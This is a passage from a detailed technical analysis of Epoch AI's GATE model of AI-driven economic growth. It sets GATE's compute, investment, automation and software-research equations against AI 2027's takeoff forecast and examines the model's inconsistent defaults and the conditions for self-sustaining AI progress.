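The takeoff forecast takes its assumptions about the leading company's chips from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a separate document by Romeo Dean of the AI 2027 team. Dean estimates how much AI-relevant compute the world can produce, given the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. He then considers how companies share out that compute and what they use it for, and derives the size of the scenario's training runs from this. He measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing performance of one Nvidia H100.

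In the scenario, OpenBrain trains an early version of its Agent-2 system with about 10²⁸ operations in late 2026, roughly 200 times GATE's figure for the largest training run at the start of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection that relies heavily on Dean's, reports that the AI Futures Project expected global AI compute to draw 435 gigawatts of power by 2030.

Europe 2031 itself expects slower growth, and it attributes the same view to forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. It puts the annual growth factor of AI compute at 3.4 historically, about 2.2 today and 1.25 by 2031. It expects the main bottleneck to be extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. GATE has no such bottleneck, so its planner can always get more chips by paying more, until the stock is ten orders of magnitude larger than at the start and heat from the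 machines becomes a problem.

In Dean's forecast, the supply of chips depends mainly on how many factories can make. The later part of the forecast partly accounts for the takeoff, since by then companies urgently want chips for experiments and for running AI. But the takeoff simulation has no mechanism that makes the stock of chips grow faster when AI becomes more valuable. This is a reasonable simplification for a one-year takeoff because factories take a long time to build.

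A single company can grow faster than the world's supply, however, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading labs were using in December 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
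| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and development in 2025 and the rest to run its products. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A lab with a superhuman coder could therefore bid for a large pool of existing chips without waiting for new factories. GATE cannot represent this because it does not model individual companies.

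These estimates also show how low GATE's starting point is. In GATE, the whole world starts 2025 with 10²⁸ operations a year, which is what about 330,000 H100s could do. By the end of that year, OpenAI alone had about five times as much compute. Epoch AI deliberately chose a low figure. The estimates it started from were 10 to 30 times as high, and it reduced them because AI developers could not use all the hardware they counted.

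### Modelled and actual spending

The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, according to Potlogea and Ho. They compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners have committed to Stargate, a data-centre project. The $25 trillion includes research as well as chips.

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025. GATE's planner spends about 60 times as much. Some of the four companies' spending was not on AI, and other companies invested too, but adjusting for both would still leave a very large gap. In 2026, Epoch AI described AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. That is less than 1% of world output, although Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's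 share of American GDP.

The world now invests about 27% of its output. If that investment continued and the planner put another 24% into AI, consumption would have to fall by a third in a single year. GATE allows this because households don't have to agree to it and the model doesn't limit how fast consumption can change.

Under GATE's adjustment-cost formula, even spending all $25 trillion on chips would multiply the starting stock of compute by only about six in a year. Spending $400 billion would multiply it by 2.3. So although the planner spends about 60 times as much as the companies did, it ends the year with less than three times the compute that $400 billion would give.

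Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why nobody invests $25 trillion. AI companies capture only part of the benefit they create, and investors do not know how far automation will go. Investors may also expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits heavily. They may be unsure what it would cost to automate physical work, which requires robots, or assume that the future will resemble the past. Finally, GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho cannot tell which of these reasons matters most. They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but evidence to be weighed against the harm that AI development may do.

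It is weak evidence, because the planner's figure for 2025 depends on information that no investor had in 2025. A gap this large could just as well mean that the model is missing something important, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge. Actual spending has roughly doubled each year since 2024. That growth could reflect investors gradually learning the information that GATE's planner has from the start, or a boom that will later collapse.

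### The two add-ons

Epoch AI built two optional add-ons to bring the planner's investment down.

One deals with the benefits of research that spread to other companies, which the company paying for the research has no reason to count. Users set a research wedge, 8 by default, and the planner decides as if research spending were that many times smaller. Potlogea and Ho tried 10 and found that it barely changed investment in 2025.

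The equations suggest why. With a research exponent of 0.14, a planner who believes that only a tenth of the research money counts still expects 72% of the true rate of progress. The wedge also leaves the planner's estimate of what chips are worth untouched. (The equation that Epoch AI prints for the effect of an extra research dollar lacks a division by the wedge. Taken literally, it would make research look more productive.)

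Epoch AI's accounts differ on whether the wedge affects only the planner's estimate of returns or the actual returns as well. In *GATE*, the planner underestimates how productive research is when drawing up the plan. The economy then follows that plan with research at its true productivity, and the planner never notices that progress is faster than expected. The Epoch AI documentation says that the wedge also lowers the actual returns to society and calls the add-on "quite conservative" for that reason.

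The other add-on makes the planner unsure how much of the economy's work AI can ever do. Users give the planner several possible ceilings, each with a probability. Once automation passes a ceiling, the planner rules it out and shifts its probability to the ones that remain. Epoch AI's example starts with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it never stops. When automation passes the halfway point, the documentation splits that 50% equally between the other two, which gives 55% and 45%. The rule in the paper scales the remaining probabilities up in proportion, which gives 60% and 40%. Full automation always turns out to be possible unless the user rules it out.

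This add-on has a much larger effect. Potlogea and Ho combined the research wedge with a planner who sees a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it reaches 100%. In the model, AI investment in 2025 fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. That is still about 40 times what the four technology companies spent.

Even with the add-on, the planner knows far more than a real investor. The possible paths are identical until they reach their ceilings, so the planner still knows exactly how much compute it takes to automate each task below the ceiling. Epoch AI's own range for the compute needed for full automation is 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations. An investor facing that uncertainty would have good reason to build more slowly and wait for results.

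### A planner is not a market

The model has a single planner decide how the whole world invests, though no such planner exists. In *GATE*, Epoch AI says it uses one to avoid arbitrary assumptions about AI markets, such as how many companies compete and how much of the gains they keep. A planner also makes the model much easier to solve. Epoch AI thinks the results may be a reasonable forecast if the main markets turn out to be competitive.

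Economists often use planners this way because of a theorem that under ideal conditions, which are hard to meet, a competitive market allocates resources efficiently, as a planner would. In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub notes that GATE has no markets for research and so does not offer its planner as a stand-in for a market. He adds that if markets were sufficiently complete, the planner and the market would lead to the same path, apart from the effect of research benefits that companies fail to capture. The two could match exactly if researchers earned the full value of their ideas through patents and similar rights.

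Golub considers the planner a reasonable starting point, but he wants Epoch AI to add taxes, subsidies and other forces that pull real investment away from the planner's choice. Some of these forces increase investment. When the winner takes most of a market, companies may overspend on research in the short run to improve their chances of a monopoly. AI can also do harm that its developers do not pay for, such as a loss of control over weapons or political instability. The planner does not account for this harm either, so its level of investment may not be the best for society.

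The planner also makes GATE harder to test. A model with markets would predict wages and interest rates, and Epoch AI would like such predictions because markets react to expected events before they happen. The Ramsey rule allows a rough version of this test. If consumption per person were about to grow by 20% a year, as it might in GATE's faster scenarios, lenders with the planner's preferences and foresight would require a return of 34%. Governments in 2026 still borrow at a small fraction of that rate, so lenders either do not expect such growth or do not expect to share in it.

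## How GATE turns compute into automated tasks, and where its scale of capability ends

The planner invests so much in compute because AI trained with more of it can do more of the work that people now do. GATE uses a single function to convert compute into the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. That share is its only measure of AI capability, and it stops at 100%, whereas AI 2027's last two milestones describe AI that is far better than any person.

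### The automation function

GATE ranks every task in the economy by the training compute an AI needs before it can do the task. At the start of 2025, AI can do the easiest 10%. The share of tasks AI can do stays at 10% until effective training compute passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, until the share reaches 100% at the full-automation requirement and stays there.

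The FLOP gap is the distance from the threshold to the full-automation requirement, in orders of magnitude. If C is effective training compute, T the full-automation requirement, Δ the FLOP gap and f₀ the starting share, then between the threshold and T

share of tasks = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

The default for T is 10^36.5 operations, about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Epoch AI takes this value from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI.

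Users set the FLOP gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and T. That distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude and the default fraction is 55%, so the gap is 5.9 orders of magnitude and the share starts to rise at about 4 × 10³⁰. (One heading in *GATE* gives 52% instead, which would roughly double the threshold.)

With these defaults, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points. At 10³² operations, AI is 1.44 orders of magnitude past the threshold and can do

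10% + 90% × 1.44 / 5.94 ≈ 32%

of all tasks. At 10³⁵ it is 4.44 orders of magnitude past the threshold and can do 77%.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for the FLOP gap is weak. It cites forecasts that AI could do a substantial share of work within a decade. At current trends, training compute grows about 100,000-fold in a decade, which gives roughly the default threshold. But if those forecasts are right, automation should already be well advanced by then, not just beginning to rise.

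GATE's starting share must be above zero because otherwise running AI would have no value at the start. Epoch AI bases the 10% figure on historical data, not on an estimate of how much work today's chatbots could do. It works backwards from the share of world output spent on computing, which reached about 0.1% by the 2000s. It also cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017.

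Compute is the function's only input. *GATE* acknowledges that a data shortage could delay automation, especially of tasks that AI has to learn through physical experiments. It also cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's finding that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Those are raw operations, so better algorithms could postpone the problem, but the model doesn't include this limit.

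### Running AI for longer instead of training it more

An AI can often do a harder task if it computes for longer while doing it. A chess program plays better when it searches further ahead, and a language model can write many solutions to a problem and choose the best. In GATE, more running compute can therefore make up for a smaller training run. By default, 100 times as much running compute has the same effect as 10 times as much training compute.

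GATE limits how much running compute can substitute for training compute. Epoch AI draws on work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who found that developers can increase running compute by two to six orders of magnitude in exchange for less training, depending on the task. Developers can also train a model for longer than usual to reduce the compute needed to run it by about one order of magnitude. GATE adds this to the middle of the first range, four orders of magnitude, for a maximum of five orders of magnitude of running compute. That is equivalent to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, or a factor of about 316.

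The automation function uses this enlarged figure, so the training runs themselves can be much smaller than the full-automation requirement suggests:

| Largest training run (effective operations) | Equivalent with the most running compute | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ (start of 2025) | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 10% |
| 10²⁸ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 10% |
| 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³² | 39% |
| 10³² | 3 × 10³⁴ | 70% |
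| 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³⁶ | 100% |

The share of tasks automated starts to rise once the largest training run is about 230 times its size at the start of 2025. If it keeps growing by five orders of magnitude a decade, reaching that size would take just under five years, and full automation would take about 17 years. *GATE* similarly reports that, even with modest returns to research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

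These dates depend heavily on the full-automation requirement. If it is 10³³, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the largest training run would have to grow sixfold before the share of automated tasks started to rise, and about 60,000-fold for full automation. If it is 10⁴¹, the top of the range, the run would have to grow 24,000-fold for the share to start rising and 6 trillion-fold for full automation. Epoch AI counts the requirement, the FLOP gap, and the returns to hardware and software research among the settings that matter most.

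### Digital workers and what they cost to run

Even when AI can do a task, the planner still has to decide how much compute to spend on doing it. GATE measures the result in digital workers. One digital worker is an AI that does as much of a task in a year as one human worker would:

digital workers on a task = running compute given to the task / running cost per worker

If i is a task's place in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, the default running cost in effective operations a year is

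running cost = 10^(15 + 9i) × penalty

The penalty is 1 if the largest training run is big enough for the task. Otherwise it is the square of the factor by which the run falls short, so a task that needs 100 times as much training compute as the largest run takes 10,000 times as much compute to run.

Suppose the largest training run is 10³⁰ operations and a task needs 10³² to avoid a compute penalty. AI can already do the task, but each digital worker uses about 7 × 10²¹ operations a year, so one H100 chip can run only four. If the planner increases the training run to 10³², the same chip can run about 43,000. The extra training is therefore worthwhile when the planner wants many digital workers.

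This also means that AI may be able to do a task long before it is worth using AI for that task. When the largest training run reaches 10³⁴ operations and AI can in principle do everything, a digital worker on the hardest task still uses 10²⁹ operations a year. That is ten times the whole world's compute at the start of 2025 in GATE. The planner can leave such a task to people until larger training runs sufficiently reduce the compute AI needs to do it.

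Epoch AI bases its figure of 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest task on early software for reading printed characters. It assumes about a million operations per character and 20 characters a second, or 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a year, and rounds up. For the hardest task, it starts from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year. Epoch AI raises this to 10²⁴ because the brain is very efficient.

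GATE places all the tasks between these two along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. At the start of 2025, the world's compute could run more than a trillion digital workers on the hardest task that AI can already do, compared with a human workforce of 3.6 billion. If AI could do the hardest task of all without a penalty, the same compute would run only 10,000 digital workers on it. No one has measured where particular jobs fall between these extremes.

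A larger model usually costs more to run because each step uses more parameters, but in GATE's formula a larger training run never makes a task more expensive. *GATE* notes that it may be cheaper to give simple tasks to smaller models, but it assumes that the most advanced model does everything and expects this simplification to matter little. Golub asked Epoch AI to clarify how running costs grow with model size.

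### Where AI 2027's milestones fall

GATE counts tasks, while AI 2027 compares AI with people in a particular field, so an AI could advance far on one scale and barely move on the other.

Training compute gives a rough way to compare the two models. In AI 2027, OpenBrain does a training run of about 10²⁸ operations in late 2026, a few months before it has a superhuman coder. If algorithms improved at GATE's starting rate of 70% a year from the start of 2025, that run would let AI do about 16% of the economy's tasks under GATE's defaults. If the full-automation requirement were lowered to 10³³, the share would be about 54%.

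If training compute then stayed fixed, as in the takeoff forecast, and software efficiency rose to GATE's default ceiling of 10,000 times its 2025 level, AI could do about 70% of tasks. Under GATE's defaults, better algorithms alone would therefore never get OpenBrain from that training run to full automation.

This comparison gives the compute available around the time of the superhuman coder, but not where coding ranks among the world's tasks. That rank greatly affects how much compute the coders need to run. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. AI 2027's standard of 30 times the number at 30 times the speed would then mean at least 900,000 digital workers. With 2025 software and no penalty, under GATE's formula they would need 14 H100s if coding were at the 30% mark, about 7,000 at the 60% mark and 3.6 million at the 90% mark. The last figure is about twice what OpenAI had at the end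 of 2025.

GATE has one list of tasks, which covers the whole economy and has no separate share for AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead describes both GATE and Davidson's model as splitting AI research into many tasks and estimating the compute gap between 20% and 100% automation. This description makes GATE sound easier to match with AI 2027 than it is.

The model also does not separate cognitive from physical work. In *GATE*, Epoch AI says the distinction is likely to matter a lot because AI has so far progressed more slowly in the physical world. It left the distinction out because including it would make the model slower to solve, and because there are no good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks or of how robots would do them. The model's list of tasks is fixed, so AI never creates new kinds of work.

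| AI 2027 milestone | Place on GATE's scale | What the scale misses |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Depends on the rank of AI research's coding tasks | The benefit of finishing work sooner |
| Superhuman AI researcher | At or above the superhuman coder | The same, plus research as good as the best person's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | The same place as the superhuman AI researcher | All improvement beyond the best person |
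| Superintelligence | The hardest cognitive task; 100% only if AI can also do all physical work | The same, for every kind of cognitive work |

The superhuman and superintelligent researchers are at the same place on GATE's scale because they do the same tasks, only with different skill. In GATE, the extra training compute that separates them would let the AI do other, harder tasks, perhaps ones unrelated to research. A superintelligent researcher that could not do other work, such as repairing a pipe, would still fall short of full automation.

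GATE therefore omits most of what the takeoff forecast covers. Of the roughly 118 years of human research in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median case, 114 come after AI has matched the best human researcher. With AI's help, that research takes a little over half of the ten-month takeoff.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the model before its release. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he says GATE does better than earlier models at representing how AI earns money and how investors put that money into chip factories. But he objects that its assumptions amount to "ignoring superhuman performance (via either speed or quality)", which he considers a fatal flaw in a model of takeoff. He wants to know how AI gets better at research as its training compute grows, and whether very capable AI could build chip factories faster or do without them.

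Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review, skipped or skimmed some sections, and was unsure whether he could fix the problem by changing the settings. He also wondered how GATE handled diminishing returns to software research near its limits, which it does with a ceiling on software efficiency. But the equations largely support his point about superhuman performance.

In GATE, speed only adds to the effective number of digital workers, so 30 working at 30 times human speed are equivalent to 900 working at human speed. That is reasonable for answering customers' questions. But when each step of a project depends on the one before, a worker who is 30 times as fast can finish a month's work in a day, while 900 workers at human speed cannot.

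GATE does not model work of superhuman quality. Users can lower the full-automation requirement so that AI reaches human level sooner, reduce the compute needed to run each digital worker so that there are more of them, or replace the automation function with one of a different shape. But none of these changes lets a digital worker have an idea that no human worker would have had. This could matter a lot in AI research, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's highest multipliers come from better choices of experiments, which more workers of ordinary skill might not make.

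GATE's main result does not require superhuman AI, since Potlogea and Ho find that economic growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. But leaving out superhuman ability could still matter before full automation, the period GATE is meant to cover, because AI can surpass people at some tasks before it can do all of them, as chess programs did decades ago. For example, AI might become far better than people at research while it still struggles with physical work.

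In *GATE*, the launch announcement, Epoch AI thanks Greenblatt for his review but does not answer the objection. Its documentation concedes part of the objection, that there may be valuable tasks beyond human ability for which further training would be useful. In the model, training compute falls to zero once AI can do every human task. The planner then has almost nothing left to gain from a more capable AI, whereas OpenBrain would have good reason to keep training.

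Leaving out superhuman AI probably makes GATE's progress too slow, but another simplification makes it too fast. *GATE* acknowledges that the model lets AI without a body replace people at every task, although many tasks would need robots or other equipment. Automating plumbing, for example, takes only compute in the model.

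## Research by AI systems and research bought with money

In AI 2027, better AI speeds up research directly, but in GATE the planner has to pay for faster progress. If GATE's AI became able to do everything an AI researcher does, software would keep improving at the same pace until the planner raised the research budget. Raising the budget has so little effect that even spending all of world output on research would not produce the fivefold speed-up that AI 2027 attributes to its superhuman coder.

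### The law for software efficiency

GATE's equation for software has the same form as its equation for chips:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ × (1 − log S / log S_max)

S is software efficiency, which starts at 1, and R is how many dollars the planner spends on software research each year. The constant θ makes the growth rate start at 70% a year.

As with chips, the research exponent λ sets how much extra spending helps, and the fishing-out exponent φ sets how much harder progress becomes as S rises. If λ were 1, doubling the budget would double the growth rate. If λ were 0, extra spending would have no effect. The last factor, the ceiling, reduces growth to zero as S approaches its maximum, S_max.

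Apart from that last factor, the equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, who used it to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same equation, with "effort" or investment as the input. A modeller can measure the input in researchers or dollars, but the right value of λ depends on the choice.

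If the planner kept the research budget at its starting level for ten years and progress never got harder, software efficiency would grow about 200-fold. With the fishing-out exponent φ and the ceiling included, it would grow 42-fold or 21-fold, depending on which of Epoch AI's two published values of φ the model uses.

### Conflicting defaults

Several other defaults also differ between the paper and the documentation, or between the paper's own text and tables:

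| Setting | *GATE*, parameter table | *GATE*, text | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research exponent λ | 0.0625 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Fishing-out exponent φ | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.112 (implied) |
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting research budget | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The 0.0625 looks like a slip, because it is the bottom of the range in the text and the table gives 0.14 as the lower bound. The $10 billion is in a heading, but the calculation below it multiplies 50,000 researchers by $100,000 each to get $5 billion. *GATE* also calculates θ from an exponent of 0.14 and a budget of $5 billion. The documentation's values of 0.14, $5 billion and 10,000 are therefore the best guide to the defaults.

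The fishing-out exponent, φ, is harder to determine. The documentation gives only the ratio λ/φ, which it calls the returns to software research, as 1.25. Dividing 0.14 by 1.25 gives a φ of 0.112, but in the paper Epoch AI divides 0.4, the research exponent for researchers, by 1.25 and gets 0.32.

The paper's method makes more sense if the ratio of 1.25 describes researchers, as the 0.4 does, because how much harder research gets as software improves shouldn't depend on whether one counts the people or their pay. If the 1.25 does describe researchers, φ stays at 0.32 when the input changes to dollars, and the ratio falls to 0.44. If it describes dollars, the documentation is right. The choice between these readings determines whether progress can sustain itself.

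### Why the research input is money

*GATE* measures research in dollars, which Epoch AI says avoids tracking human and AI researchers separately. Epoch AI adds that as AI reduces the need for human researchers, "framing inputs in terms of overall investment rather than labor becomes increasingly relevant". Users who expect people to remain the bottleneck can lower λ.

Dollars measure research well only while a dollar buys a constant amount of it. Suppose AI made research labour 100 times cheaper. A budget of $5 billion, which used to pay 50,000 researchers, would now buy the work of 5 million. With an exponent of 0.4 for researchers, software would improve 6.3 times as fast. Nothing would change in GATE, because R would still be $5 billion.

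In GATE, AI helps research only indirectly, by raising the output from which the planner funds it. If both output and the research budget doubled, software progress would speed up by about 10%. This effect comes only after AI has made the world richer. If AI masters research long before most other work, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, GATE will leave out most of the resulting acceleration.

Readers have found this part of GATE confusing. Greenblatt was unsure how the model let better AI speed up research, and he found its 95th percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median takeoff. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes GATE's research input as depending partly on the share of tasks automated, but in GATE's equations it does not.

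GATE also omits AI's effect on research outside AI, such as work on new materials or better management. *GATE* explains in a footnote that the current release does not allow for "the AI automation of research or other activities" that raise output mainly through general productivity. The model holds that productivity constant, even though AI might speed up its growth. It does include software research, but treats it as something the planner buys.

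### What the exponent of 0.14 assumes

The exponent of 0.14, like the one for chips, is 0.4 (for researchers) multiplied by 0.35 (for turning money into researchers). With an exponent of 0.4, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 32% faster, partly because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

With an exponent of 0.35, doubling the budget buys only 27% more research labour. Epoch AI attributes this to rising pay, since good researchers are scarce and companies bid against each other to hire them.

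The discount of 0.35 is plausible for human researchers but hard to justify for AI researchers, because a company can get more of them by running more copies. If it can move chips from other work, twice as many chips will run twice as many copies, with no rise in price. The discount then disappears and the exponent returns to 0.4.

Chips can become scarce too, and a rush to run AI researchers could raise chip prices. GATE already includes steep adjustment costs for expanding the stock of chips, so applying the 0.35 to AI researchers as well would count much of the same scarcity twice.

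While people still do part of the research, some of the budget must pay their salaries. The exponent should therefore rise gradually from 0.14 toward 0.4 as AI takes over. Users can set a higher exponent, but it stays fixed throughout a run, so it also speeds up progress in the years before AI can do research.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) shows how AI can change the returns to research spending, which GATE fixes in advance. In his framework, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

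In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that 30 times as many workers would make research three times as fast. That implies an exponent of 0.32, slightly below Epoch AI's 0.4, so the two teams roughly agree about how much extra researchers speed up research. They differ much more over how a company gets those researchers, since the company in AI 2027 can copy its AI.

Speeding researchers up, unlike adding more of them, doesn't increase duplicated work. If nothing else held them up, researchers working five times as fast would make progress five times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. But they also have to wait for experiments, which need compute, so 1 is an optimistic figure even for very fast AI. It is also the top of the range that Epoch AI considers for λ.

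### What a fivefold speed-up would cost

To make software progress M times as fast in GATE, the planner has to multiply research spending by

M^(1/λ)

The fishing-out exponent and the ceiling don't appear in this formula because they are the same with or without the extra money at a given level of software efficiency. AI 2027's multipliers also compare people and AI at the same point, so this speed-up is GATE's closest equivalent to them.

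With an exponent of 0.14, a fivefold speed-up takes 5^(1/0.14), or about 98,000, times the starting budget. That is $490 trillion a year, or four and a half times world output. With an exponent of 0.4, it takes 56 times the budget, and with an exponent of 1, five times. The cost of matching AI 2027's first three multipliers is then:

| Research exponent | 5 times as fast | 25 times as fast | 250 times as fast |
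|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | $490 trillion | More than $10¹⁹ | More than $10²⁶ |
| 0.4 | $280 billion | $16 trillion | $4,900 trillion |
| 1 | $25 billion | $125 billion | $1.25 trillion |

At the default exponent, even the planner's investment would not be enough. If all of the $25 trillion that it puts into AI in 2025 went to software research, progress would be only 3.3 times as fast. Spending all of world output on software research would make progress four times as fast.

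Removing the 0.35 discount makes the fivefold speed-up affordable at $280 billion a year, less than the $410 billion that four American technology companies put into capital spending in 2025. The planner could even match the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier of 25 for about 14% of world output. It still could not reach the multiplier of 250, because Kokotajlo and Lifland base that figure on researchers who choose much better experiments, and GATE's planner can buy only more research of the usual kind.

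These sums depend on the starting budget, which is a rough guess. Epoch AI started from a count of about 20,000 people writing machine-learning papers in 2019 and assumed that there were 50,000 researchers by 2025, each with a salary of $100,000. It considers a budget anywhere from $1 billion to $25 billion possible. At the top of that range, the fivefold speed-up would cost $1.4 trillion with an exponent of 0.4. The estimate also covers only salaries, although AI companies spend heavily on compute for research.

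### When progress feeds on itself

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, AI does the research, so research labour is proportional to the level of software, while compute for experiments stays constant.

The same assumption can go into GATE's equation. Leaving out the ceiling for the moment and replacing R with a multiple of S gives

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − φ)

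Progress accelerates if λ is larger than φ, because the extra research more than makes up for the growing difficulty. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though research keeps increasing. If the two are equal, software efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate.

If the exponent on researchers is 0.4 and the fishing-out exponent is 0.32, the growth rate rises by about 6% each time software efficiency doubles. If the exponent on researchers is 0.14, the growth rate falls by 12% with each doubling. The discount for turning money into researchers is therefore enough to make growth slow down instead of speed up.

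The documentation's φ of 0.112 reverses that result. Since λ, at 0.14, is larger than φ, progress accelerates, though the growth rate rises by only 2% with each doubling. With the documentation's λ/φ ratio of 1.25, λ is larger than φ whatever value the user picks for λ.

Epoch AI explains the ratio to users by saying that returns above 1 give hyperbolic growth, which in theory reaches infinity at a definite date, while returns below 1 give slowing progress even with increasing investment. This is true if research input grows as fast as software efficiency. But GATE's research input is money, and the planner can increase spending faster or slower than software efficiency grows.

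To keep software progress at its starting rate of 70% a year, the planner would have to multiply research spending by about 3.4 each year if φ is 0.32, or by about 1.5 if φ is 0.112. Both figures leave out the ceiling, which makes the task harder. Spending that started at $5 billion and grew 3.4-fold a year would exceed 2025's world output in the ninth year.

### The ceiling on software efficiency

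The ceiling works as it does for chips, but the default maximum of 10,000 is only four orders of magnitude above the starting level. When efficiency reaches 100, halfway to the maximum on a logarithmic scale, the ceiling factor alone halves the growth rate.

This slowdown begins immediately. The first doubling of software efficiency reduces the growth rate by 7.5%, which is more than the 6% that the feedback adds with exponents of 0.4 and 0.32. So with the default ceiling, progress doesn't accelerate even if research input grows in proportion to software efficiency and the 0.35 discount is gone:

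| Software efficiency | Ceiling factor | Yearly growth, λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32 | Yearly growth, λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.112 | Yearly growth, λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 75% | 35% | 56% | 63% |
| 100 | 50% | 15% | 40% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 5% | 21% | 30% |

With φ at 0.32, progress accelerates at the start only if λ is above about 0.43, or if λ stays at 0.4 and the ceiling is above about 270,000. The ceiling matters much less if the right exponent for AI researchers is near 1. Growth would then reach about 31 times its starting rate, when software efficiency was a little over 2,000, before the ceiling slowed it down.

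Epoch AI calls its estimate of the ceiling on software improvement highly speculative and gives three arguments whose results differ widely. The first concerns ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Epoch AI uses a theoretical lower bound on the number of parameters a system needs to fit the data smoothly, and estimates from it that about 10¹¹ operations could be enough for training. The best system Epoch AI cites took 4 × 10²¹, so software could improve by ten orders of magnitude. The calculation in effect assumes that one picture of each class is enough to learn from, because it counts only 1,000 classes and 400 image patches for each.

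The second argument compares how efficiently AI and people learn. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, while Davidson supposes that today's methods would need about 10³⁶ to train an AI that can do everything people do. If AI could learn as efficiently as people, the number of operations needed for training could fall by twelve orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI relies most on recent history. Studies of language models and computer vision found that software efficiency rose by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or four in a decade. Epoch AI thinks another four orders of magnitude are more likely than not and uses that as the default. In the documentation, it considers gains from 100-fold to 10¹²-fold plausible.

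The history gives a lower ceiling if one uses GATE's own growth rate. Epoch AI sets the starting rate at only 70% a year because it thinks progress toward automating all work is slower than progress on narrow benchmarks. At that rate, a decade brings a 200-fold improvement rather than a 10,000-fold one. Any claim that the next four orders of magnitude are as likely as the last four should use the same measure of progress for both.

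AI 2027's takeoff forecast has no fixed ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for a possible ceiling only by including very long human-only research times at the upper end of their ranges. Their median case involves about 118 years of human-only research. Under GATE's equation without the ceiling, that much research at the 2025 budget would raise software efficiency more than 10,000-fold, which is more than GATE's default ceiling allows.

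### The evidence for the exponents

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/φ from past growth. If software efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, the ratio is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if software efficiency doubled every year while research input doubled every two years, the ratio would be 2. Estimating λ alone is harder because it requires periods when research effort changed by different amounts.

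In a 2024 study, Erdil and others estimated the ratio for several kinds of software at between 0.5 and 3. They had by far the best data for the chess program Stockfish, which is the source of the 0.4. Davidson's range is 0.8 to 5, with a geometric mean of 2. GATE's default of 1.25 is just above the threshold of 1, but both ranges include values above and below 1. Both ranges also describe research done by people with little help from AI.

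*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that these estimates of the ratio are probably too high, because companies greatly increased their compute as they hired researchers during the period the estimates cover. Some new algorithms may work only because researchers had enough compute to find or use them. If so, an estimate that credits the whole gain to research exaggerates what research can do alone. This is a bigger problem for AI 2027's takeoff, in which training compute stays fixed, than for GATE, in which the planner keeps adding chips.

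The same paper points out that existing estimates measure how efficiently developers train AI but not how efficiently they run it. Running AI more efficiently would also let a company use more AI researchers on the same chips, so the true ratio could be higher. Nobody knows whether research effort improves training and running efficiency equally well. Economists have validated models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

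*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) drops the assumption that research input grows in proportion to software efficiency. In GATE's notation, its condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

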